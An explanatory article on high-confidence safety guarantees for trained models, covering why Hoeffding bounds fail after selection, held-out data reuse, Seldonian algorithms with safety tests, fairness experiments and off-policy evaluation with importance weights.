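# High-confidence guarantees for trained models: from a bound on a sample mean to a promise about a learned policy

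## What a bound on a sample mean says, and why training breaks it

A high-confidence guarantee for a machine-learning model is a claim that the model's average loss stays within a stated limit, with a stated small probability that the claim is wrong. Loss is a measure of bad outcomes, such as mistaken diagnoses or harmful answers from a chatbot. People want such guarantees when they must decide whether to deploy a model before they can observe it in use. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the average of the population it came from. The inequality applies directly to a model that was fixed before the sample was collected. But a learning algorithm usually chooses a model because it did well on the sample, and for a model chosen this way the same formula can be badly wrong.

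A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that maps a situation to an action. A language model is a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the response as the action. A *cost* is a number that measures how undesirable an outcome is. Costs here run from 0 to 1, and in the simplest case a reviewer marks a response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The *true average cost* of a policy is its expected cost over the distribution of situations. With 0-or-1 marks, this is the probability that a prompt drawn from that distribution gets a harmful response. An evaluator can't observe this number directly, only the *sample mean*, which is the average cost over the n prompts tried.

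### The bound for a model fixed in advance

Take a chatbot whose developers have finished with it. An evaluator draws n prompts at random, collects the responses and records their costs. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, writes Hoeffding's inequality for this situation as follows. With probability at least 1 − delta,

true average cost ≤ sample mean + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

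Delta is the error probability the user will accept, and the right-hand side is an *upper confidence bound*. For n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, ln(1/delta) is about 3.0. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0015, and the square root of that is 0.039, a margin of 3.9 percentage points. If 20 of the 1,000 responses are harmful, the bound is 5.9%, and even if none are, it is 3.9%.

Shrinking the margin takes many more prompts than raising the confidence does. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, and a margin of one point at the same delta takes about 15,000. Cutting delta from 5% to 1% only widens the margin from 3.9 to 4.8 points.

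The formula requires *independent samples*, meaning that knowing the outcome on one prompt doesn't help predict the outcome on another. Suppose an evaluator draws a single prompt, copies it 1,000 times and tests a chatbot that fails on half of all prompts. The sample mean is then either 0 or 1, so it misses the true mean of 0.5 by 0.5, however many copies the evaluator makes. Drawing without repeats from a finite log of prompts also makes the samples dependent, but Hoeffding proved that the same bound holds in that case.

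The proof shows where the bound relies on independence. Let X be the cost on one prompt, μ the true average cost, and ε the margin. The bad event is that the n shortfalls μ − X add up to nε or more.

1. Multiply the sum of shortfalls by a positive number λ and take the exponential. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity with average a reaches t with probability at most a/t), the chance of the bad event is at most the average of this exponential divided by e^(λnε).
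2. Because the costs are independent, the average of the exponential splits into a product of n separate averages. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), since a shortfall has mean zero and a range no wider than 1.
3. The best choice of λ is 4ε, which makes the failure probability at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to delta and solving for ε gives the margin.

So the argument works only if the costs are independent and each has expectation μ. Fitting the model to the same prompts can violate both conditions.

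In Hoeffding's inequality, only the sample is random, while the model and its true average cost are fixed. Seldin warns that the usual way of writing the inequality is easy to misread as a probability statement about the true average. It is safer to picture many evaluators testing the same chatbot, each on a fresh draw of 1,000 prompts. In the long run, at most 5% of them compute a bound below the true average, and they cannot tell from their own data that this has happened.

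### The fixed model and the returned model

Two statements sound nearly alike:

- For this fixed model, the bound fails with probability at most delta.
- The model my algorithm returns is safe with probability at least 1 − delta.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for a model chosen before the sample is drawn. Someone about to deploy a trained model wants a guarantee that still holds when the model depends on the sample, since the algorithm would have produced a different model from other data.

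Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, distinguish safe algorithms from safe policies in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains policies from rewards. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it proposes a policy performing below a user-chosen baseline is at most delta. When they call a single policy safe, they are expressing a belief about that policy given the data. Thomas and other co-authors later built a general framework on the same idea in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). Its first step is to write down the researcher's goal, which is to find a good algorithm, before the algorithm's goal, which is to find a good solution. The error probability then applies to the whole procedure, including every choice made along the way.

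Hoeffding's inequality holds for every fixed model, but this does not imply that it holds for the model returned by training. Nagarajan (2021) explains why in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*. Treating the returned model as fixed requires fixing the data that produced it. The costs on those data are then fixed too, and with nothing random left, the inequality shows only that the sample mean is close to itself.

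Nagarajan also explains the error in terms of misleading samples. Each model has a set of samples on which it looks much better than it is. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that this set is small, at most a fraction delta of all the samples one might draw, but it doesn't identify which samples are in the set, and the set can differ between models. An algorithm that uses the sample to choose a model may therefore choose one for which that sample is misleading, and the inequality does not rule out that this happens every time.

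Seldin suggests checking whether replacing a sampled prompt with a fresh one could change the model. A fixed model would stay the same, but a model fitted to the sample might have come out different. For the fitted model, the sampled prompts therefore no longer represent future ones.

### A model that memorises the sample

As an extreme case, suppose an algorithm returns a policy that behaves well on exactly the 1,000 sampled prompts and badly on all others. Suppose also that users' prompts are so varied that these 1,000 are a negligible share of them. The sample mean is 0, so the formula gives a bound of 3.9%, but the true average is close to 100%. This happens whichever prompts the evaluator draws, so the "95% confidence" bound fails on practically every sample.

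Hoeffding's inequality still holds here. If we fix one such policy and its list of 1,000 good prompts, then test it on a fresh sample, it will misbehave on nearly every prompt, the sample mean will be near 1, and the bound will be correct. A sample could mislead us about that policy only if it consisted largely of prompts from the list, which essentially never happens by chance. The algorithm makes this happen every time because it builds the list from the sample.

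The same failure can occur without a perverse model. Seldin describes a learner that tries to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. There are 2n students, and the learner sees n random draws from them. It may assign "odd" and "even" to ID numbers in any way, so it can always fit the sample with no errors. But at least half the students remain unseen, and for them it can only guess, so its expected error rate is at least 25%. With n = 1,000, Hoeffding's formula would again have given an upper bound of 3.9%.

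Real neural networks have enough capacity to do this. Nagarajan recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with a random one and trained a network in the ordinary way. The network still reached zero error on the training images, but it did no better than chance on new ones. The same network, trained by the same method on the correct labels, classifies new images well.

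The second result matters as much as the first. Training does not generally produce models that only memorise their training data, and a low cost on that data often goes with a low true average cost. But the training error was zero in both runs, so Hoeffding's formula gives the same number for the useful network and the useless one. The inequality therefore does not explain why the number is right when it is right for a trained model.

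### Keeping the model that passes

A milder kind of selection causes the same problem. Suppose a team trains two chatbots, both unsafe, tests them on the same 1,000 prompts and releases one that passes. Neither model has memorised anything. Each test has at most a delta chance of wrongly passing its model, but the team releases an unsafe model if either test does so. The error rate of the whole procedure can therefore be as large as 2 delta, as Thomas and colleagues point out. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. With twenty unsafe models and twenty independent tests, each wrong 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

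Seldin compares selection from data to an archery trial in which each candidate gets one shot. A single poor archer is unlikely to hit the bull's-eye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them will probably hit it and be selected for the competition.

The 64% figure rests on two assumptions that often fail. The first is that the tests are independent. Models that share most of their training tend to fail on the same prompts, so a sample that makes one look better than it is tends to do the same for the others. For this reason, Seldin notes that the number of candidates matters less than how different they are. This overlap usually lowers the figure. In the worst case, where no two models falsely pass on the same sample, twenty tests could produce a false pass every time.

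The other assumption is that each test errs 5% of the time. Hoeffding's bound holds for every distribution of values between 0 and 1, which makes it very cautious when harms are rare. If the limit is 5% and a single fixed chatbot's true rate of harm is just above it, the chatbot passes only if at most 11 of its 1,000 responses are harmful, when about 50 are expected. The probability of that is less than one in ten billion, so even twenty such tests would leave a negligible chance of a false pass. Many practitioners prefer tests with narrower margins, such as Student's t, whose actual error rate can come much closer to 5%. When it does, the arithmetic of repeated testing is nearly accurate.

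A cautious bound does not help either once the search is large enough. The learner in the birthday example chose among 2^(2n) rules, one of which was certain to fit the sample perfectly. Training a large network also searches an enormous range of models, and every step is guided by the same costs that the formula would later average.

### How a held-out set becomes training data

The standard precaution is to hold out part of the data from training and measure the finished model on that part. The model is then independent of the held-out data, so Hoeffding's bound applies to it as it would to any fixed model. This works as long as nobody uses the result to choose anything. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) observes that in practice people rarely use a held-out set only once.

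Some repeat uses of the held-out data are easy to overlook. With early stopping, a developer halts training when the cost on the held-out data stops falling. Developers also use held-out results to compare hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. Or they save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different moments in training, and release the one with the lowest held-out cost. Training doesn't fit the model's weights to the held-out prompts in any of these cases, but the prompts still help decide which weights get released, so they count as training data for the purposes of the bound.

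The size of the resulting error depends on the search. Suppose twenty models each have a true failure rate of 5%, and their failures are independent. On a held-out set of 1,000 prompts, the lowest of the twenty sample means will be about 3.8% on average. The apparent improvement is due to chance, since all twenty models have the same true rate.

Seldin shows how a careful person can make this mistake. A student splits the data into three parts, trains a simple classifier on one, tunes it on another and measures its error on the third, the test set. The error is disappointing. The student repeats the steps with a neural network, gets a lower test error and keeps the network. That decision used the test set, so the network's test error is biased. Seldin's rule for data sets is "It's not about how you call it, it's about how you use it!" A valid estimate would need either fresh data or a correction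 for choosing between the classifiers on the test set.

Dwork and colleagues measured how much reusing a held-out set can inflate accuracy estimates. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 numerical attributes, and gave every example one of two labels at random. The attributes carried no information about the labels, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the training data and also correlated in the same direction, above a modest threshold, in the held-out data. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a simple vote and measured its accuracy on the same held-out set. Over 100 repetitions, this accuracy averaged more than 63%, while accuracy on fresh data was at chance.

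For a classifier fixed in advance, Hoeffding's margin with 10,000 examples and delta = 0.05 is 1.2 percentage points. The same inequality puts the chance of a 13-point overestimate below one in 10^146. The analyst routinely got an overestimate that large after using the held-out set only to confirm which attributes looked promising. According to Dwork and colleagues, cross-validation, in which the analyst rotates the roles of training and held-out data, would not have helped, because the same examples would still have been used both to select attributes and to evaluate the classifier.

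It is also hard to count the comparisons in such a process afterwards. An analyst who lists all the candidates before looking at the held-out data can easily allow for their number. When each choice depends on earlier results, no such list exists, and some choices may be a person's decision to try something else after a poor score.

Researchers have developed four main remedies. The first is to finish choosing the model and then run a single safety test on data that played no part in the choice. The second is to widen the margin enough to cover every candidate the search considered. The third is to reuse the data but limit their influence on the choice, for instance by making sure that changing one data point would barely change the outcome. The fourth is to start from a policy already known to be safe and control how far the new policy moves from it.

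## Testing one finished candidate on data it never touched

Of the four remedies, a single test on untouched data is the easiest to prove correct. It is the core of a general design for learning algorithms that Philip Thomas and co-authors introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues developed the design further and compared it with rival methods in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

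### What a Seldonian algorithm must do

The user of a Seldonian algorithm supplies a definition of unacceptable behaviour and an error probability, delta. The definition is a function g, which is positive for an unacceptable model and zero or negative for an acceptable one. For a chatbot that may answer at most 5% of prompts harmfully, g is the true average cost minus 0.05. The algorithm must then satisfy

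Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − delta.

Here D is all the data the algorithm receives, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns. Only D is random. If many teams each collected their own data and ran the same algorithm with delta = 0.05, at most about 5% of them would get an unacceptable model.

The requirement applies to the algorithm because the obvious requirements on individual models don't work. Thomas and colleagues consider two of these. The first requires each model to be acceptable with probability at least 95%, but a particular model either is acceptable or isn't, so that probability is 1 or 0. The algorithm would then simply have to return an acceptable model, and nobody knows in advance which models are acceptable. The second limits the search to models that the data support with 95% confidence, which brings back the multiple comparisons problem.

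Developers more often discourage bad behaviour by adding a penalty for it to the training objective. They must then choose a weight for the penalty, and the right one depends on the data. A doctor or a hiring manager can say what rate of harm is tolerable but has no easy way to choose the weight. Even a well-chosen weight gives no guarantee. In a simulated hiring problem, Thomas and colleagues tried a weight that brought the average bias of the trained models close to the limit, but with small data sets, training still often produced models well over it.

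### From data to an answer

Many different algorithms could meet the requirement. UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, an online tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, where Thomas works, describes a basic one:

1. Split the data into two parts, the *candidate data* and the *safety data*.
2. Use the candidate data to train and choose a single model, the *candidate*.
3. Run the *safety test*: measure the candidate's costs on the safety data and compute the upper confidence bound from them, once.
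4. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return *No Solution Found*.

A candidate chosen in the second step only for its usefulness will often fail the safety test, so the algorithm predicts whether each model it considers would pass. It computes the bound as the safety test would, but with costs from the candidate data, and it uses nothing about the safety data except their size. It then picks the most useful of the models it expects to pass. In the code of UMass' *Candidate Selection*, a model that seems likely to fail gets a score of −100,000 minus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds the limit, so the search moves towards models that are closer to passing.

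### Why the guarantee holds

Call it a false pass if the algorithm returns a candidate whose true average cost is above the limit.

1. Suppose the candidate data have come out in some particular way, along with any random numbers that training uses. The candidate is then one definite policy.
2. The safety data are independent of all this, so they are still a fresh random sample. The candidate's costs on them are independent, and each has the candidate's true average cost as its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies.
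3. If the true average cost is within the limit, a false pass is impossible. If it is above the limit, the candidate passes only when the upper confidence bound falls below the true average, which happens with probability at most delta.
4. The chance of a false pass is therefore at most delta however the candidate data come out, and so it is at most delta on average over all the ways they could come out.

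In symbols, with C for the candidate data, Pr(false pass) = E[ Pr(false pass | C) ] ≤ delta.

The best argument for the method is that its proof assumes nothing about how the candidate was trained. The candidate can be a straight line or a neural network with billions of weights, trained well or badly. The safety test requires only that the search for a candidate never touched the safety data, whereas correcting for the search would require knowing something about it, such as how many models it considered or how much a single data point could sway it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses this design for language models.

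A developer could even submit a model that another company trained, provided that company never had the safety data. The test could accept or reject the model but not change it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes this limit, stating that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that a third party has already trained.

The guarantee holds only if no choice depends on the safety data, which rules out revising a failed candidate and retesting it on the same data. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies a related test to clinical decisions, warns that adding candidates after a failed test would require a new argument for validity.

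### An example with 5,000 prompts

Suppose a team has 5,000 prompts, a harm limit of 5% and a delta of 0.05. It trains a chatbot on 2,000 of the prompts and keeps 3,000 for the safety test. Hoeffding's margin is √(ln 20 / 6,000), or 2.234 percentage points, so the chatbot passes if its measured rate of harm is at most 2.766%. If 82 responses are harmful, the bound is 4.97% and the algorithm returns the chatbot, but with one more harmful response the bound is just over 5% and the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

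The chatbot is likely to pass only if its true rate of harm is well below the limit. At a true rate of 2%, it passes more than 99% of the time. At 2.5% it passes about 81% of the time, and at 3% only about 21%. At 4% it is still within the limit but almost never passes.

Most of this strictness comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative. With Student's t, which accounts for how much the measured costs vary, the chatbot could pass with up to 131 harmful responses. But Student's t treats the sample mean as normally distributed, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee rests on such an approximation.

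The choice of bound can decide whether the method is usable. In the simulated hiring problem, the Hoeffding version needed data on about 300,000 past applicants to return a model more than half the time. The Student's t version needed about 10,000, and its error rate was still below delta.

### Why candidates do worse on the safety data

Because of the search, a candidate usually looks better on the candidate data than on the safety data. The problem is worse when usefulness and safety conflict, because the most useful model that seems likely to pass is then often a borderline one, and some borderline models seem likely to pass only by luck. In the chatbot example, such a candidate would have a measured rate of harm of about 2.75% on the candidate data. If its true rate is 3%, it will fail the safety test about four times in five.

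The UMass tutorial deals with this by doubling the margin when predicting the result of the test, but not in the test itself. It calls the doubling "a hack". If the team in the example doubled Hoeffding's margin, the search would accept only models with at most 10 harmful responses on the 2,000 candidate prompts, instead of 55 with the plain margin. A model that good would very probably pass, but the team might have to give up a lot of usefulness to get it. The tutorial doubles the narrower margin from Student's t, which in this example would be about 1.2 points after doubling, compared with 4.5 for Hoeffding's doubled margin.

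A poor choice of inflation can make the algorithm return worse models or none, but it cannot push the chance of a false pass above delta. It is unknown whether doubling is enough in general. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether the chance of No Solution Found shrinks to zero as the data grow without limit, if some model meets the constraint with room to spare.

The team also has to decide how to split its data. A larger share for training tends to give a better candidate and a more realistic prediction of the test. A larger share for testing narrows the margin. For 5,000 prompts, a 5% limit and Hoeffding's bound, the options include:

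| Candidate prompts | Safety prompts | Margin (points) | Most harmful responses that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 3.87 | 11 (1.10%) |
| 2,000 | 3,000 | 2.23 | 82 (2.73%) |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 1.94 | 122 (3.05%) |

Going from 3,000 safety prompts to 4,000 raises the passing rate by only a third of a point but halves the training data. With only 1,000 safety prompts, the candidate has to be nearly harmless. There is no general rule for the best split. Thomas and colleagues used 20% of the data for candidate selection in their regression algorithms. The code in UMass's *Safety Test* uses 40%. UMass calls that figure arbitrary and says the best split is an open question.

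Splitting the data can make it harder to find an acceptable policy when the effects of interest are small. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) used data from a technology company's experiment with text messages to its users. It compared 2,949 policies for deciding who should get the messages, looking for one that would keep more users without raising costs by more than half. A policy that looked safe on one part of the data often failed on the other. With about 12,000 observations and bounds valid at any sample size, splitting the data and correcting for all 2,949 policies each found an acceptable policy in at most 34% of runs. *SNPL*'s own method, which uses all the data both to choose and to test, found one in 99%.

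Small test sets cause a different problem when the bound is approximate. In runs with 500 observations or fewer, Cho and colleagues found that up to 44% of the policies returned after a split broke a constraint. The worst case was a split that left only a quarter of the data for the test. They had set delta at 10%, but delta limits false passes as a share of all runs, including those that return nothing, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, they expect such errors when approximate bounds are used on small samples.

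### Predicting student grades

Thomas and colleagues tested their algorithms on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exam scores. They counted a model as unfair if its average error (predicted grade minus actual grade) differed between men and women by more than 0.05. Because the gap can go in either direction, their test computes an upper bound for each direction and allows each bound an error probability of delta/2.

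Standard methods did badly on this measure. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with gaps of 0.27 or 0.28. Three versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty could also reduce the gap, but the result depended on its weight. The measured gap was 0.04 with a weight of 1.0 and 0.26 with a weight of 0.1, and a user would not know beforehand which weight to pick.

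This experiment shows that the constraint can be met with a modest loss of accuracy, but it is weak evidence about the error probability. Thomas and colleagues trained each model on all the students but one, predicted the grade of the one left out, and repeated this for every student. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms returned a model each time. But any two of those training sets were almost identical, so the 43,303 runs give little more evidence about the error probability than a single run would.

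A second experiment does test the error probability. Here the algorithms only had to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0. Thomas and colleagues applied five definitions of fairness in turn, each with delta = 0.05:

| Definition | What it compares between men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Smaller share at least 80% of the larger |
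| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of successful students wrongly predicted to fall short | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of unsuccessful students wrongly predicted to succeed | Difference of at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | Differences adding up to at most 0.35 |

The experiment had 250 trials for each definition of fairness and each training set size. Each trial drew a new training set from the records, then measured the model's fairness on a larger set of other students. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness constraint in fewer than 5% of trials throughout. Standard classifiers usually broke it at every sample size.

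The comparison also included Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two methods designed for fairness. Each broke the limit under at least one definition of fairness. With small training sets, they often broke it even under the definitions they were built for.

The two competing methods were at a disadvantage because neither was designed for all five definitions of fairness and both always returned a model. A Seldonian algorithm could return No Solution Found, which counted as no violation. It often did so when there was little data, which partly explains its low failure rate there. With enough data, it consistently returned fair models with accuracy close to that of the best alternatives.

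The research group later repeated the second experiment with new software. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* reports 50 trials per sample size, a limit of 0.2 for demographic parity and a newer version of Fairlearn. The new Fairlearn came close to the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the old version never did, but it still broke the constraints, most often the one on disparate impact. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data before it returned anything, but it was the only method that met the constraints at every sample size. Since the same group ran both experiments, the second is a useful check on the original code but not an independent replication.

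*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) presents software meant to let software engineers use these methods without being specialists. Users can build a constraint from ready-made blocks in a graphical interface. The toolkit's Engine then trains a candidate and tests it. Its Experiments Library plots accuracy, how often the algorithm returns a model, and how often that model breaks the constraint.

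One demonstration used artificial data and required models to predict house prices about equally well in two zip codes. Ordinary linear regression failed this fairness constraint every time. The Engine's models never failed it, but they were less accurate, and the Engine needed about 1,000 data points to return any model. Hoag and colleagues describe the toolkit's guarantees as provable, but *Tutorial E* notes that the toolkit supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms, so in practice the guarantees depend on an approximation.

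### When the answer is No Solution Found

An algorithm that ignores its data and always answers No Solution Found satisfies the requirement, since it never returns an unacceptable model. Thomas and colleagues concede this, but reply that the designer should look for the most useful algorithm that meets the requirement, and one that always refuses is useless. A low failure rate therefore means little unless we also know how often the algorithm returns a model, and their plots show both.

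A serious algorithm can behave like this trivial one if it has too little data. In the chatbot example, Hoeffding's margin is wider than 5 points when there are fewer than 600 safety prompts, so even a chatbot that gives no harmful responses cannot pass. The user sees the same answer, No Solution Found, whether there was too little data, the search was poor, or no model could meet all the user's constraints at once. Thomas and colleagues say that how to explain the refusal to the user is an open problem.

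The other difficulty is what to do when the algorithm returns no policy. Thomas and colleagues add No Solution Found to the list of possible outputs and define it as acceptable. They have in mind cases where an existing system can keep making the decisions. In their diabetes experiment, a new insulin policy must not cause more low blood sugar than the current one, and keeping the current policy automatically meets that condition.

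An absolute limit offers no such protection. Suppose a company's present chatbot answers 8% of prompts harmfully, and its replacement fails a test with a 5% limit. If the company keeps the old chatbot, its users face more harm than the limit allows, yet the run still counts as a success under the guarantee. The company would have to switch off the old chatbot or find another fallback that it has good reason to think is safe. Sometimes no safe fallback exists, because someone has to make a decision and every available choice carries risk. Thomas and colleagues accept that their framework may not work in those cases.

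## Testing a policy on records made by another policy

A safety test needs outcomes from the candidate policy itself. For a chatbot, these are easy to get without exposing any user to it, because the team can run it on stored prompts and have reviewers read the responses. A new rule for dosing insulin can't be tested this way, because its outcomes depend on how a patient's body responds to the dose, and the records cover only the doses that the old rule chose. Advertisers have a milder version of the problem, since a website records how a visitor reacted to the advertisement it showed, but not how they would have reacted to a different one. In both fields, a bad policy can do damage as soon as it runs, so people want evidence about it beforehand.

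*Off-policy evaluation* uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to turn such an estimate into a confidence bound. Its main application was Adobe's software for targeting advertisements. Instead of cost, the paper uses *return*, a score from 0 to 1 for a whole record. Higher returns are better, so the paper needs a lower confidence bound, whereas the chatbot example needed an upper one.

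### Reweighting the old records

A record is a sequence of situations and actions, one pair per step, together with its return. Its probability is a product of two kinds of factors. The policy determines the chance of each action in each situation. The world (the patient's body, or the visitor's mood) determines the chance of each new situation. Switching policies changes only the action probabilities. If we divide the record's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, the unknown factors cancel and leave the *importance weight*:

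w = [new(a₁|s₁) / old(a₁|s₁)] × … × [new(a_T|s_T) / old(a_T|s_T)].

Here T is the number of steps, and new(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in situation s. Computing this requires only the action probabilities of the two policies, not a model of the patient.

The weighted return is w × R, where R is the record's return. Its average over records made by the old policy is

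Σ P_old(record) × [P_new(record) / P_old(record)] × R(record) = Σ P_new(record) × R(record),

which is the new policy's average return. The weighted return is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that it is right on average.

The cancellation works only if the old policy has some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If a clinic always gives the same dose in the same situation, its records give no evidence about other doses. With returns, a missing action makes the estimate too low, which is the cautious direction, because the sum leaves out terms that cannot be negative. Weighted costs would also come out too low, and a harmful policy would look safe. This can be avoided by weighting 1 − cost, computing a lower bound on its average and subtracting that bound from 1. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) uses the same reversal to get an upper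 bound from a method built for lower bounds.

### How a few records come to dominate

Suppose the old policy chooses between actions A and B by tossing a fair coin, and the new policy picks A 90% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.8 if the old policy chose A and by 0.2 if it chose B. Suppose also that the return is 1 on every record. The new policy's true expected return is then 1, and the estimate of it is the average weight.

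| Steps | Largest weight | How often it occurs | Records needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1 in 2 | 64 |
| 10 | 357 | 1 in 1,024 | about 14,000 |
| 20 | about 127,000 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 2 million |

With ten steps, records with at most one B are about 1% of the total but have 74% of the weight. With twenty steps, two thirds of the weight is on about one record in 5,000. A sample of 1,000 records contains none of these about four times in five, and the estimate then averages only 0.32. The estimate is still unbiased because samples that do contain such a record can overshoot by a lot.

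The average squared weight in this example is 1.64 to the power T, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives the general form of this result and notes that it applies even to evaluating a single policy. The result can hold even when the old policy acted at random and its records contain enough information to evaluate any policy by other means.

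### A bound that survives large weights

Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest value an observation could take, which makes it too wide to be useful here. Thomas and colleagues tested the bound on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, using 100,000 records of up to 20 steps. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, although the largest they saw was about 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound was about minus 5.8 million, for a quantity known to lie between 0 and 1.

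Their solution was to cap each weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the real one. The capped values lie between 0 and c, and an existing inequality that uses their observed variance then gives, with probability at least 1 − delta,

average return ≥ mean − √( 2V ln(2/delta) / n ) − 7c ln(2/delta) / (3(n − 1)),

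where the mean and the variance V are those of the n capped values. A low threshold throws away real return, and a high one widens the margin. The threshold must not depend on the records used in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it on one twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest. On the Mountain Car records this gave a lower bound of 0.154.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) applied the truncated bound to a simulated advertising problem, with a variant of the weights and 100,000 records. Visitors had clicked on 0.432% of the old policy's advertisements. The lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447%, and the actual rate in the simulator was 0.496%. The data therefore supported a relative gain of about 3%, which may be enough to approve the change, although the true gain was about 15%.

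### Searching for a better policy

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* combines the bound with a policy search. The algorithm uses one fifth of the records as candidate data and four fifths as safety data. The proof for a data split also applies here because the weighted returns of a fixed candidate are independent and have the right expected value.

As in the basic Seldonian algorithm, the search picks the most useful policy among those predicted to pass the safety test. Here, the most useful policy is the one with the highest estimated return. The search estimates return with *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This estimate is biased but varies less, and the bias can't weaken the guarantee because the safety test doesn't use the estimate.

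With few records the search tends to find policies that only seem excellent. Thomas and colleagues limit this by mixing each policy with the old one:

mixed(a|s) = α × new(a|s) + (1 − α) × old(a|s).

If α is 0.5 and the old policy takes an action 40% of the time, the mixed policy takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. A small α keeps the candidate close to the old policy but rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation within the candidate data.

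On Mountain Car, with delta at 5%, the truncated bound allowed the algorithm to improve the policy with 900 records, or 400 with cross-validation. With 50 records and no cross-validation, the algorithm never changed the policy. The plotted comparison covers only 50, 200, 900 and 5,000 records, so the threshold without cross-validation may be somewhat below 900.

These experiments used an estimate of the old policy's return as the baseline and treated it as exact. The guarantee is therefore only that the new policy beats this estimate. If the estimate was too low, a policy slightly worse than the old one could pass without violating the guarantee.

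### Improving in rounds

A company that adopts a better policy may want to use the new records to improve it again. *Daedalus*, an algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, repeats the search and the safety test. In each round, it runs the policy with the best estimated return among those accepted so far. It collects a fixed number of new records, adds a fifth of them to the candidate data and the rest to the safety data, and searches again. If a new policy passes the test and has a higher estimated return than those already accepted, Daedalus accepts it and empties the safety data, so that it tests later candidates on new records.

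With the truncated bound, the chance of accepting a policy below the baseline is at most delta in any one round. Over several rounds the chance of at least one such mistake can grow. Let B₁ be the event that Daedalus accepts a bad policy in round 1, and so on up to B_k. Then

Pr(B₁ or … or B_k) ≤ Pr(B₁) + … + Pr(B_k) ≤ k × delta.

This is the *union bound*, and it holds no matter how the rounds depend on one another. With delta at 5%, it limits the chance of a mistake to 50% over ten rounds, but over twenty the limit reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. Running each test at 0.5% keeps the chance to at most 5% over ten rounds, but widens the square-root part of the margin by about 27% and the other part by about 62%.

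*Daedalus2* never discards its safety data. Its tests become more precise as records accumulate, but the records used to test a candidate may also have influenced the choice of that candidate. The first round's safety data determine whether the first candidate passes, and therefore which policy runs next. That policy affects the new candidate data, and through them the choice of the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests this candidate partly on the first round's safety data. It also uses safety data to estimate which accepted policy is best.

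Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers Daedalus and not Daedalus2, but they recommend Daedalus2. They argue that old safety records have little influence on later candidates, that the larger tests are a big advantage, and that the conservatism of the truncated bound should far outweigh any error. They add that with this bound the guarantee remains exact until the first policy change, because until then the old policy produces all the records, whatever the test results.

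The claim that the influence is small is plausible, because the safety data affect later rounds only through a few discrete outcomes: whether a candidate passed and which policy on a short list runs next. One could get a proof by dividing delta among the possible sequences of outcomes, though the correction would grow with each round. The appeal to caution is less convincing because it applies only to the truncated bound. The bootstrap, which resamples the records thousands of times to estimate how much their average varies, is designed to have an error rate close to delta, so it leaves much less room for extra error. The versions of Daedalus2 that used the bootstrap improved fastest, with as few as 50 records.

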